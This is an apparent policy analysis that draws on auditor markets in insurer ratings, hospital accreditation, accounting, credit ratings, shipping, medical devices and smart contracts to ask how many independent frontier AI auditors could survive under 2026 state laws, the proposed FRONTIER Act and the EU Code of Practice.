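Insurance buyers need to know whether an insurer will be able to pay claims years later. A.M. Best, incorporated in 1899, was for most of its history the only company that published ratings of insurers' financial strength. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) examines what happened when Standard & Poor's (S&P), already a leading rater of bonds, entered this market. No law had kept S&P out. It got its opportunity when many insurers ran into trouble in the mid-1980s and critics blamed A.M. Best.

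S&P announced its first insurer ratings in 1987. In 1991 it began to publish unsolicited ratings, based only on public data and capped at BBB, a middling grade. It removed the cap in late 1994. The table shows how many American property and liability insurers had a full rating from each agency, and what share of the industry's assets those insurers held.

| Year | A.M. Best: insurers | A.M. Best: share of assets | S&P: insurers | S&P: share of assets |
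|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1,110 | 92% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1995 | 1,563 | 92% | 36 | 4% |
| 1996 | 1,603 | 93% | 281 | 49% |
| 1998 | 1,660 | 95% | 354 | 51% |
| 2000 | 1,582 | 95% | 258 | 28% |

S&P rated hardly any insurers for eight years, then within a single year came to rate insurers holding half the industry's assets. A.M. Best did not lose business, because insurers bought S&P's rating in addition to the one they already had from A.M. Best.

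Doherty and colleagues explain this with a model that starts from Lizzeri's, in which a monopoly certifier may reveal only that quality exceeds some minimum. They add that buyers dislike uncertainty. An insurer's quality, v, lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers value its policies at

E[v] − a × Var[v]

Here E[v] is the average quality of all insurers with the same rating, Var[v] is the variance of their quality, and a measures how much buyers dislike being unsure of their insurer's quality. If a is 0, this is Lizzeri's model. If a is larger, a very broad rating becomes unattractive, and the agency does best with several narrower ones. It still leaves some insurers unrated, because the contrast with them lets it charge the others more.

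For example, suppose a is 12 and the best possible insurer's policies are worth $100. A sole agency then earns the most by rating only the top half of insurers and giving its lowest grade to those whose policies are worth between $50 and $75. Policies in that grade are worth $62.50 on average, and buyers take off $6.25 for the uncertainty, so every insurer in it gets $56.25, even one whose policies are worth $74. Three-quarters of the insurers in the grade would get more if buyers knew their exact quality.

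A rival can sell those insurers a second rating. If it offers one only to insurers worth between $65 and $75, buyers value that group at $69 and the insurers with only the first rating at $55.25, so the rival can charge up to the difference, $13.75. Because the rival succeeds by being stricter, the model predicts that an entrant will require more of an insurer than the established agency does for a comparable grade, and that its customers will be the better insurers within each of the established agency's grades.

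To test this, Doherty and colleagues needed a measure of quality that came from neither agency. They used the accounts of American property and liability insurers from 1989 to 2000 to estimate each insurer's chance of failing within a year. Their sample had 24,236 yearly observations of insurers that survived and 217 of insurers about to fail. The estimated chance of failure averaged 0.8% for the survivors and 9.2% for those about to fail.

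From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer with an S&P rating was 56% less likely to fail than the average insurer with an A.M. Best rating. Yet the two agencies' average grades were about the same, so S&P seems to have required more for each grade. When both rated the same insurer, they gave the same grade in 58% of cases, while S&P gave the lower grade in 38% and the higher one in 4%.

That comparison could understate S&P's strictness, because insurers that expected to do well were more likely to hire it. After correcting for this statistically, Doherty and colleagues found that S&P's standards were 0.43 grades stricter on a four-grade scale. Insurers that were safer than others with the same A.M. Best grade were also more likely to buy a second rating, as the model predicts, though this effect weakened over time.

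The size of the gap depends on how the two rating scales are matched. Of the 725 cases in which S&P gave a lower grade, 649 were insurers that A.M. Best placed in its top category and S&P in its second. The study matches only S&P's AAA with A.M. Best's A++ and A+, so an insurer rated A+ by A.M. Best and AA by S&P counts as a disagreement. Doherty and colleagues report similar overall results with other ways of matching the scales, and the failure estimates support the same conclusion. But in 1999 and 2000 S&P's customers were no longer safer on average than A.M. Best's, so an entrant's first clients may not be typical of its later ones.

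A.M. Best responded in 1992 by splitting its A+ grade into A++ and A+, and its B+ grade into B++ and B+. Insurers rated A++ had an average 0.18% chance of failing within a year, close to the 0.16% for S&P's AAA, while those rated A+ had a 0.27% chance. The timing is consistent with competition having made A.M. Best reveal more, although Doherty and colleagues accept that the timing alone is not conclusive.

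This is the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found for corporate bonds, where ratings got worse as Fitch grew. Doherty and colleagues point out that Fitch was a third agency in the bond market, while S&P was the second to rate insurers. They add that bond issuers commonly needed two ratings and insurers did not, so an insurer had no reason to pay S&P unless buyers would learn something from its rating. But the model Doherty and colleagues use leaves out careless work and, like Lizzeri's, bribery. The insurer evidence shows that a second auditor can compete by being strict, but the bond evidence gives reason to doubt that every later one will.

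A.M. Best is still important. In *Rating Agencies*, Feldblum (2021) writes that it mainly rates insurers, while S&P, Moody's and Fitch mainly rate bonds. In *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, Basten and Kartasheva (2025) find that A.M. Best judges insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than American regulators do.

### Four conditions that helped rivals enter

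| | Product safety | Hospitals | Insurer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established auditor | UL | Joint Commission | A.M. Best |
| Share before | Unknown, but a monopoly for some equipment | 88% in 2008 | 92% of assets in 1989 |
| Share after | At least 80% of equipment listings in 1995 | 83% of accreditations in 2021 | 95% of assets in 2000 |
| Trigger | MET's lawsuits and the 1988 rule | DNV's plans from about 2005, then the 2008 statute | Insurers' failures and S&P's decision to enter |
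| Time until rivals won real business | Up to a fifth of listings after 7 years | 11% for DNV after 13 years | 9 years |
| Position now | Major laboratory, share unknown | Still the largest | Still a leading rater, share unknown |

Four things seem to have helped the newcomers: legal recognition, clients who were unhappy with the established auditor, a reputation from related work, and readers who would accept a second auditor. None was fully present in every case.

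Legal recognition mattered least in insurer ratings. Nobody needed a licence to rate insurers, yet A.M. Best had almost no competition for decades, and S&P then entered without any change in the law. A new law helps competitors enter only if the old one was keeping them out. The White House accord doesn't name an auditor, so a firm that wants to audit frontier AI is currently closer to S&P's position than to MET's, though it still needs each developer's permission. Accreditation rules for AI auditors could change that.

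The hospital case is the hardest to explain by unhappy clients. Harvard Kennedy School's *Joint Commission Memo* describes critics who objected that the Joint Commission rarely revoked an accreditation, even after serious malpractice. Hospitals had little reason to leave an inspector for being lenient, though patients and politicians had reason to be angry. In fiscal 2021, only 59 hospitals withdrew from the Joint Commission, about 2% of its total, and some of those may have closed. Its competitor DNV could grow without a mass departure because even a small minority of several thousand hospitals is many customers. Among six AI developers, an unhappy minority might be one company or none.

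MET had the weakest reputation of the three newcomers. Leonard Frier started it in 1959 with no other staff, and it mostly tested electrical equipment for the state of Maryland. It entered the market only after three lawsuits and stayed far smaller than UL. S&P had rated corporate debt since the early 1900s. Over 70% of the insurers that bought its new rating belonged to groups whose debt it already rated, compared with about 20% of those that stayed with A.M. Best alone. A reputation in a related field therefore seems to matter more for growing than for entering a market. Among possible AI auditors, the accounting firms that already audit developers' accounts come closest to S&P's advantage.

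Readers were slowest to accept a second auditor's name in product safety. When OSHA proposed to drop UL's name, a contractors' association warned that a change could confuse the public, which relied on familiar labels. Eurofins' *UL Certification* says that many people in the industry still wrongly think they need UL's approval. Eurofins may exaggerate because it sells the alternative, but UL's share in 1995 suggests the problem was real. Rivals still won customers, so an entrant can survive even while many readers prefer the older name.

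Acceptance by the readers of its reports doesn't guarantee an auditor fast growth. CMS, the reader that matters most to a hospital, accepted DNV's accreditations in full from the day it approved DNV, but DNV still took 13 years to reach an 11% share. S&P grew faster by selling a second opinion, which let insurers keep the rater their customers already trusted. In the entry models' terms, S&P added openings to the market instead of competing for existing ones. An AI auditor could do the same if Anthropic kept Accenture and hired another firm to check particular claims more strictly. Developers with the best controls would gain the most from a stricter second check, provided customers or insurers rewarded them for it.

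### When permission changed little

The Healthcare Facilities Accreditation Program had CMS approval to accredit hospitals from 2000 but barely grew. PSQH calls it the oldest programme that CMS had approved. It had 89 hospitals in fiscal 2019 and merged with ACHC the following year. In 2021 the combined body had 80, about 2% of hospital accreditations. DNV, which started in 2008 under the same rules, had almost five times as many.

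The reason for the difference is unclear. DNV says its inspections missed fewer serious problems than its main competitors' did in 2018, according to CMS data. That might attract hospitals that want a thorough check, but CMS warns that the figures are of limited use for judging an accreditor.

DNV's results also varied widely by type of hospital. It won approval to accredit small rural hospitals, which Medicare calls critical access hospitals, in December 2010, and by fiscal 2021 it had 28% of their accreditations. It won approval for psychiatric hospitals in July 2020, but 14 months later the Joint Commission still had all 545 accreditations. The short time and the pandemic, which delayed many inspections, may partly explain this. But the pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because DNV did 56 first inspections of general and rural hospitals in fiscal 2021.

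Rural hospitals may have been easier for DNV to win because two-thirds of them had no private accreditor and relied on state inspectors. DNV could sign up those hospitals without persuading them to leave a competitor. Only 13% of psychiatric hospitals had no private accreditor. If the same holds in AI, a new auditor's best prospects are the four accord signatories that had apparently named no auditor by early December, and that group will shrink as each signs its first contract.

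## Industries with several established auditors

Since 2002, four firms have audited nearly all of the largest American and British companies, while hundreds of smaller firms audit smaller clients. No firm has joined or left the group of four in that time. Credit rating, ship inspection, medical-device assessment and blockchain software auditing also have several auditors each, for different reasons.

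### How eight accounting firms became four

In the mid-1980s, eight accounting firms could audit a large multinational company. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study Congress required from its audit office, GAO, traces how they became four. Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young in June 1989, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross two months later. Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand in 1998, and Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Two other proposed mergers might have reduced the number further, but Andersen and Price Waterhouse called theirs off in 1989, and Ernst & Young and KPMG withdrew theirs after American and European competition authorities had begun to study it.

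Partners in these firms told GAO that their clients had expanded abroad and wanted an auditor with offices in the same countries. The firms also needed expensive computer systems and training, and a merged firm could spread that cost over more clients. As partnerships, they could not sell shares to raise the money. Some merged mainly to avoid being the smallest of the large firms. These mergers look a lot like quality escalation.

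| Year | Large firms | Companies the top four audited, by sales | Companies the top four audited, by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 8 | 63% | 51% |
| 1997 | 6 | 71% | 65% |
| 2002 | 4 | 99% | 78% |

Andersen's collapse gave smaller audit firms about as good a chance to win new clients as they could have hoped for. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice over its work for Enron, and its clients left quickly. GAO tracked 1,085 of them that changed auditor between October 2001 and December 2002. Only one company with assets above $5 billion chose a firm other than the four remaining large firms. New firms therefore gain little when clients need a new auditor if those clients don't think they can do the work.

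GAO found no evidence that the mergers had weakened competition on price. It also tested whether price competition alone could produce such a concentrated market. In its model, clients choose the cheapest auditor and ignore reputation, and the firms with the most efficient mix of partners and staff can charge the least. The model predicted that the four firms would audit 64% of a sample of companies, and they actually audited 62%. Concentration by itself is therefore weak evidence of an unfair advantage, although the close match doesn't prove that clients chose on price.

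GAO used the same model to simulate creating a fifth large firm by merging the five next-largest firms, which together audited 8.6% of the companies. If the merged firm became as efficient as the big four, its share rose to 11.2%. If it became no more efficient than before, its share fell to 4.5%. Kitto's finding that merged firms attract larger clients may therefore hold for medium-sized companies, while mergers do little to help firms compete for the largest ones.

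### The four firms' share today

In the United States, the Big Four audit about 90% of the companies that the regulator classes as the largest listed businesses, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). But 230 firms audit at least one of the 6,286 companies that Ideagen counted, and firms outside the Big Four audit most of the smaller companies. The Big Four audit none of the shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a business.

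Britain has the same pattern. The British audit regulator's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (FRC, 2025) covers the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange. In 2024 the Big Four did 87% of these companies' audits and earned 98% of the fees. Other firms' share of the audits rose from 6% in 2020 to 13% in 2024, but they won mainly small ones. The average Big Four client in the index therefore pays about seven times as much as the average client of a smaller firm.

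Smaller firms have grown much faster outside the index. Their share of audits of all "public interest entities", a legal category that covers listed companies, banks and insurers, rose from 22% in 2020 to 40%. The Big Four seem content to give up some of this work. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Big Four Lose Listed Clients, Focus on Large Audits* (2026) reports that all four lost listed British clients in the three months to February, while the total value of the companies they audited rose.

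Company auditing is therefore two markets. Dozens of firms compete for ordinary clients, and four compete for the largest. The signatories of the White House accord would all be among the largest clients. A new AI auditor might find it easier to start with smaller developers, if those developers had a reason to buy audits.

### Why smaller firms rarely win the largest clients

Size partly explains why the Big Four accounting firms dominate the auditing of large companies. In 2002 KPMG was the smallest of the four in the United States, yet it had more than five times as many people as Grant Thornton, the next largest firm. A bank with offices in 60 countries needs an auditor with people in most of them.

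But many FTSE 350 companies are not that complex, and smaller firms seldom audit those either. The *Statutory audit services market study* (2019), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a "chicken and egg" problem, in which companies reject smaller firms because they lack experience of large audits, and the firms can't get that experience without large clients. Between 2013 and 2018, companies approached at least one smaller firm in about 30% of FTSE 350 tenders, and a smaller firm submitted a proposal in fewer than 20%.

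Smaller firms blame prejudice. BDO, one of the largest, told the CMA that audit quality is hard to measure, so companies judge a firm by its size and client list. A survey cited by the CMA found that 64% of FTSE 100 audit committee chairs had once worked for a Big Four firm. The CMA found no clear sign in tender documents that committees chose a well-known firm to protect themselves from blame, but it learned of a case in which investors stopped a company from hiring the smaller firm its audit committee preferred. When the pub company JD Wetherspoon moved from PwC to Grant Thornton, it wrote to its ten largest shareholders to explain the decision, and none replied. Some companies may worry more than they need to about how their investors will react.

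The doubts about quality have some basis, though. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, American inspections in 2025 found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 8% of the Big Four audits examined, 34% of BDO's and 33% of Grant Thornton's. Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these are not rates for all of a firm's work, but the gap between the Big Four and the other two firms is large.

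Established audit firms seem to lose very little business when their work is poor. KPMG had the worst British inspection results of the Big Four for three years in a row, and its share of FTSE 350 audit fees still rose from about 20% to 25% in 2018. The CMA took this as a sign of weak competition. A client unhappy with one of the four firms has only three others to try, and may already have ruled some of them out.

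Smaller firms also have their own reasons not to bid. Tenders take months, and smaller firms usually lose them. A firm that wins has to give up consulting for that client, which often pays better than auditing, and risks a ruinous lawsuit if the client fails. Recruiting is slow because a partner at a rival firm may have to give as much as two years' notice. Grant Thornton told the CMA that it had stopped bidding for FTSE 350 audits. It is now trying to return to large audits, having retreated from them after fines for poor work, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation as it tries to win top-tier* (2026).

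The larger the client, the more a small auditor would depend on its fee, which makes the auditor harder to hire. The packaging company Mondi said that its fee would have been a significant part of a smaller auditor's income, which might have threatened the auditor's independence. A small AI evaluator would have the same problem with a developer such as Google.

### How four choices become two

Independence rules further reduce a company's choice of auditors. Under European rules that Britain adopted, an auditor may not sell certain services, such as tax advice and valuations, to a large company that it audits. Its fees for permitted non-audit services may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. The company must also put its audit out to tender at least every ten years and change auditor at least every twenty.

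A company that wants a Big Four auditor and has reached its twenty-year limit with its current one can choose from the other three. If one of those is in the middle of a long tax project for the company, two remain. If one of the two already has as many clients in the industry as it wants, only one is left. GAO worked through a similar example with an oil company in 2003. Of the large American companies that had answered its survey by then, 94% said they had three or fewer alternatives to their current auditor.

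The CMA found that up to a quarter of 250 FTSE 350 tenders had fewer than three bidders. One company invited five firms, and three declined because they could not confirm that they were independent of it. When Big Four firms declined an invitation, they cited their other work for the company 57% of the time. Companies can avoid some of these conflicts by planning ahead so that a firm finishes its consulting work before the audit begins. Most companies in the CMA's sample were satisfied with the choice they had.

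The same rules help to keep several firms in business. A company that buys its audit from one firm must buy its tax advice from another, and compulsory rotation requires a second firm that can take over. Auditors also limit themselves voluntarily. EY told the CMA that it avoids relying too heavily on one industry, and that the banking regulator would probably not want one firm to dominate the audits of high-street banks. Competitors' reluctance to share an auditor, which Aobdia measured, also spreads audits across firms. With several thousand listed companies to audit, there is plenty of work for four firms even when it is divided this way.

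Governments now have their own reason to keep all of the Big Four accounting firms in business, because shutting one down would leave many companies with two or fewer auditors to choose from. GAO warned that the firms might come to see themselves as "too few to fail", and a firm that expects regulators to spare it has less reason to be careful.

### Attempts to widen the field

Compulsory rotation and tendering made companies change auditors more often, but the work mostly stayed with the Big Four. More than half of the FTSE 350 put their audits out to tender between January 2013 and the CMA's study, and the share switching auditor in a single year peaked at 14% in 2015. Most companies told the CMA that they had benefited, for instance from having someone new look at their accounts. But smaller firms still had only nine FTSE 350 clients in 2017, with about 1% of the fees. All 29 companies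 in the index that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another. Gerakos and Syverson estimate that compulsory rotation would cost American companies billions of dollars.

France has long required companies that publish accounts for a whole group of businesses to appoint two auditors from separate firms. The two divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion, for which both are responsible. This doubles the number of auditor appointments and lets a smaller firm gain experience with a large client without doing the whole audit. Mazars, which began in France, became a regular auditor of the country's biggest companies this way. However, the law does not reserve a place for smaller firms, so a company may choose two of the Big Four.

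It is less clear whether joint audits are better. Two firms may catch more mistakes, or each may rely on the other to catch them. Denmark dropped its joint audit requirement in 2005, which allowed researchers to compare joint audits with audits by a single firm. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen found that Danish joint audits had cost more, with no measurable gain in quality. The main argument for joint audits is therefore that they keep more firms capable of large audits.

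In 2019, the CMA recommended joint audits for most of the FTSE 350. It wanted to exempt any company that hired a smaller firm as its only auditor and, at first, some of the largest and most complex companies. The government consulted on the idea and later considered a weaker version called managed shared audit, in which a smaller firm would do part of the work alongside a Big Four firm. Board Agenda reported that a King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to pass, did not include a bill that could have introduced it. The idea has "long since faded from discussion", according to AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform*.

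In January 2026 the government also dropped the wider reform. The minister responsible, McDougall (2026), told a parliamentary committee that some of the measures would raise costs for business, that audits had improved since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, and that Parliament was short of time. The Institute for Government, a research organisation, called these reasons "specious" and noted that the FRC still lacks powers to promote competition in auditing.

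It is therefore still unknown whether joint audits would have worked in Britain. The FRC has turned to gentler methods. In 2026 and 2027, it may inspect and supervise smaller firms more lightly if they commit to improving their quality controls, to give them time to grow. This is risky because the FRC itself says that a gap in quality remains between the largest firms and the rest. In the United States, GAO noted in a later report, covered by CFO, that nobody had come up with a great idea for adding more large firms.

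### Credit ratings

The three largest credit rating agencies have also kept their positions after the law made entry easier. American regulators began officially recognizing certain agencies in 1975, without publishing clear criteria. A 2006 law replaced this with a formal application process, and by the mid-2020s ten agencies had registered. Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch still produced about 95% of the ratings in use.

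Registration lets an agency issue official ratings, but it doesn't guarantee that investors will want them. Many investment funds have rules that name the three large agencies, so a company that hires a different one may also have to pay one of the three for a rating. Smaller agencies have done better with bonds backed by pools of loans, partly because each deal is new and investors care less about a long series of past ratings.

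The credit rating market supports three large firms because there are thousands of borrowers, and they usually buy two ratings, which guarantees work for a second agency. The third, Fitch, has a role when the first two disagree. Some widely used bond indexes take the middle of three ratings, so Fitch's rating can determine whether a bond counts as safe enough for cautious funds. Becker and Milbourn's disputed finding that Fitch's growth made the other two less accurate suggests that a third firm may survive without improving anything.

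### Ship classification

A classification society checks that a ship's hull and machinery meet the society's technical rules, first during construction and then at regular intervals. Insurers and ports expect a ship to have a certificate from one, and many governments let societies carry out legally required inspections on their behalf. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Lloyd's Register, the oldest, dates from 1760.

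Auditor shopping is to be expected in ship classification, and it has happened. In 1998, the owner of the tanker Erika moved it from Bureau Veritas to the Italian classification society RINA. The next year, the ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled thousands of tonnes of oil. French courts later held RINA partly responsible.

The leading societies limit this kind of competition by agreeing on minimum rules. They belong to an international association whose members, about a dozen in all, cover more than 90% of the world's cargo shipping by tonnage. A member may set stricter standards than the association's but not weaker ones. An owner who moves a ship from one member to another can't easily escape the old society's findings, because the old society passes on its records and the owner must complete any overdue repairs and inspections before the new one takes over.

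National ties also help keep the number of ship classification societies up. Japan, South Korea, China, Norway, India and several other countries each have their own society, which works closely with local shipyards and the national government. There are tens of thousands of ships to inspect, so even a society with a small share has a steady income. Societies do still merge, as the Norwegian and German ones did in 2013.

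Shared rules could keep newcomers out. In 2009, after an investigation, the European Commission made the association open its membership and technical work to other societies on fair terms. AI auditors that agreed on common minimum rules would face the same suspicion, especially if there were only a few of them.

### Medical devices

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a pacemaker or an artificial hip needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor that a national government has approved. A certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the Union. Manufacturers choose and pay their assessor, and in the past some looked for a lenient one.

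Europe had about 80 notified bodies in 2012, during a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the manufacturer's quality system. Governments began to inspect notified bodies more strictly, and some lost their approval or gave it up. A new law then made all of them reapply under tougher requirements. When it took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified.

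Manufacturers struggled to find an available assessor, and many waited more than a year for a certificate. In 2023 the European Union postponed its deadlines for older medical devices to 2027 and 2028 because hospitals might otherwise have lost products they needed. The number of assessors slowly recovered to about 50 by 2025.

The number of assessors recovered because Europe has many thousands of manufacturers that need a certificate, and several countries wanted an assessor that worked in their own language. Strict approval reduced the number of firms but still left more than two, because even a quarter of 80 is 20. By contrast, a rule that removed three-quarters of today's embedded evaluators would leave only one.

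### Blockchain code

A smart contract is a program that holds money on a blockchain, a shared public record, and pays it out according to fixed rules. Anyone who finds a mistake in the code may be able to take the money, and the transfer usually cannot be reversed. In 2016 an attacker took about $60 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Projects then began hiring outside experts to check their code before launch.

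Dozens of firms entered smart contract auditing within a few years, including OpenZeppelin, CertiK and Quantstamp, along with established security companies such as Trail of Bits. They needed no licence and very little capital. A smart contract may have only a few thousand lines of code, much of the testing software is free, and two or three good programmers can finish a review in weeks. Some programmers work without joining a firm, through contest websites such as Code4rena, where they compete for prizes by finding flaws in code that projects publish.

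Newcomers can prove their skill because the code is usually public. An unknown programmer who finds a serious flaw has evidence that any client can check, so newcomers avoid most of the trust problem that holds back small accounting firms. AI evaluators can prove themselves in a similar way on models that anyone can download, but not on a developer's unreleased systems.

Low barriers to entry haven't made the audits reliable. Several firms had reviewed the code of Euler Finance, a lending service, before an attacker took about $197 million from it in March 2023. The attacker later returned most of the money. One of the auditors, Sherlock, also sold cover against such losses and accepted a claim of $4.5 million. This put into practice the LessWrong proposal that evaluators should pay for the faults they miss, although the payment was about 2% of what the attacker took.

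### Whether six AI clients could support a few firms

These industries mostly have a few large firms and some smaller ones, and frontier AI auditing could settle the same way. But nearly all of these industries have thousands of clients, while the accord has six signatories. According to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), 6,674 American listed companies paid their auditors a record $18.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, an average of $2.8 million each.

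Suppose each of the six spent $5 million a year on audits, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for their more demanding levels. At the same invented $500,000 a year per employee as before, the total of $30 million would pay for 60 people, either all at one firm or 20 at each of three. A firm of 20 could run about three projects the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI, with no money left for tools. Three firms could exist on this income, but none could fully audit two developers. If each client spent $50 million a year, each of the three firms could employ 200 people, and the number of clients would matter much less.

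Independence is harder to arrange. If three firms had two clients each and no other work, each client would supply half of its auditor's income. To keep a $5 million client below 15% of its income, an auditor would need to earn at least $33 million in total. Two such clients would bring in $10 million, so the other $23 million would have to come from other work. The firms best able to earn that are large consultancies and accounting firms, or specialists that sell testing software to ordinary businesses.

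Those outside customers also create conflicts of interest. Accenture has business partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and rules like those for auditing company accounts would probably stop it from auditing either. If there were four capable auditors and a developer had to exclude its current one and a business partner, it would have two left, one of which might already work for its closest competitor. Such rules help four firms stay in business in a market with thousands of clients, but they could leave an AI developer with no auditor to hire.

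Two or three general auditors still seem possible if developers pay well and the auditors earn most of their income elsewhere. Specialists could survive beside them as subcontractors. National loyalty would do little to raise the number of auditors at first, because all six signatories are American, though other governments might later want an auditor of their own. A group of two or three auditors would be fragile, because if one of three failed, its clients would have only two others to choose from, and possibly neither would have enough staff to take them on. When Andersen collapsed, by contrast, its clients could turn to four firms that already did the same work.

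## Laws and proposals that would set the number of AI auditors

The White House accord lets each developer choose its own auditor and agree on terms with it. Legislators have begun to write their own rules, which could change how many audit firms survive.

### Three states

Illinois, California and Virginia passed measures on AI auditors in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. The group campaigns for such laws and advised on some of these measures.

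The Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. The developer will presumably choose and pay the auditor. If the law covers all six signatories of the accord, it will require six audits a year. That is steadier work than a pilot that a client can drop, but one firm could do all of it.

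California passed two laws on AI auditing. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations, a common American name for outside AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a registry and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The registry will keep almost nobody out if joining only means filling in a form, but it will be more like a licence if firms must meet the working groups' standards to join. It seems to cover AI audits in general, so it could list dozens of firms, only a few of which could audit a frontier developer.

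Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to make recommendations, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Transparency Coalition expects the technology firms around Washington to produce AI auditing start-ups, but a licence alone would not bring them clients.

The danger is that each state will keep its own list of approved auditors, as gambling regulators do with laboratories. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills stalled, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

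### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

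Suppose a framework requires staff to test every model for biological risk before release. The yearly auditor would check that they ran the tests, and the licensed verifier would assess whether those tests could have caught a dangerous model.

The yearly audit looks open to many firms. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must show that it is competent and has access to experts on frontier models, but it doesn't need a licence. Accounting firms could probably qualify by hiring or subcontracting such experts.

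The licensed work has fewer clients and a higher barrier to entry. A co-sponsor says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The government could raise the size limits but not lower them, so changing the limits could only reduce the number of clients, although more companies might grow past them.

To get a licence, a firm would have to submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would get problems fixed, and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to name its subcontractors and show that its staff are qualified. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would judge the plan. The bill states no licence fee. The larger cost would be assembling a team and developing methods before the firm knew whether it would get a licence, and it could not recover much of that money.

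Applicants must also prove that they are independent of the AI industry. How the official interprets this could matter more than any fee, and could determine whether the bill produces several verifiers or hardly any. A strict reading would probably exclude Accenture because of its partnership with Anthropic. It might also exclude specialists that sell tools to developers, or even METR for accepting free computing. A loose reading would admit all of them.

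The hiring deadline could favour the first licensed verifier. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year of the first licence going to a firm with room for a client. If the second licence came 18 months after the first, every very large developer would have to hire before it had a choice of verifier. The first verifier might not have room for them all, and a developer without one could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Starting the one-year period at the second or third licence would reduce this problem.

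Other parts of the FRONTIER Act would help newcomers. A verifier may give specialised parts of the job to subcontractors, which apparently need no licence of their own but must follow the same rules. A biology specialist could therefore enter the market without building a full audit firm, though there might still be only one licensed verifier leading the audits.

Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity should ease Bova and colleagues' worry that fear of ruin would keep firms out of auditing, but it also rules out the LessWrong idea of making evaluators pay for what they miss.

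The threat of losing the licence would have to serve that purpose. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A verifier with several clients would then lose all of them at once. The threat would be less believable if there were only one verifier, because revoking its licence would leave every very large developer without one.

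The bill limits auditor shopping but does not end it. A verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad one. The developer could still replace a strict verifier later, or sound out several before hiring one. The government may order an extra assessment to check whether the findings can be reproduced, but an independent second opinion would require a second capable firm.

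The bill also orders GAO, Congress's audit office, to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and any barriers to entry. Congress would know if a monopoly was forming, though it would not have to act.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new frontier AI audit obligations on developers, and its sponsors had the Illinois law in mind. That would spare auditors from seeking separate approvals in different states. It is less clear whether the bill would block California's registry, which regulates auditors rather than developers. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft that would have restricted state laws for three years.

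None of this is close to being law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and was still there in September, when OpenAI endorsed it (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European code

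The European Union asks for outside tests of models, which is less than an audit of the whole company. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that follow its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models and to have qualified, independent evaluators test them too.

The developer chooses the evaluators and presumably pays them. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security but no licence, so they have to do little more than satisfy the developer to be approved.

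A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. This second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from delaying a release, but it also means a shortage raises fees less than it would under a strict requirement. A public call could help newcomers, who might otherwise not hear about the job.

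Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it has to show compliance another way. In August 2026, the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models.

| Measure | Who may audit | Who chooses and pays | Approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | Presumably the developer | No licence apparent | Enacted in 2026 |
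| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Firms on the state registry | Presumably the client | Registration, with standards to follow | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | Perhaps a state licence | Study ordered |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | The developer | No licence | In committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | A licensed verifier | The developer chooses and presumably pays | Federal licence, no fee stated | In committee in September 2026 |
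| EU Code of Practice | A qualified, independent evaluator | The developer chooses and presumably pays | No licence | Voluntary, published in 2025 |

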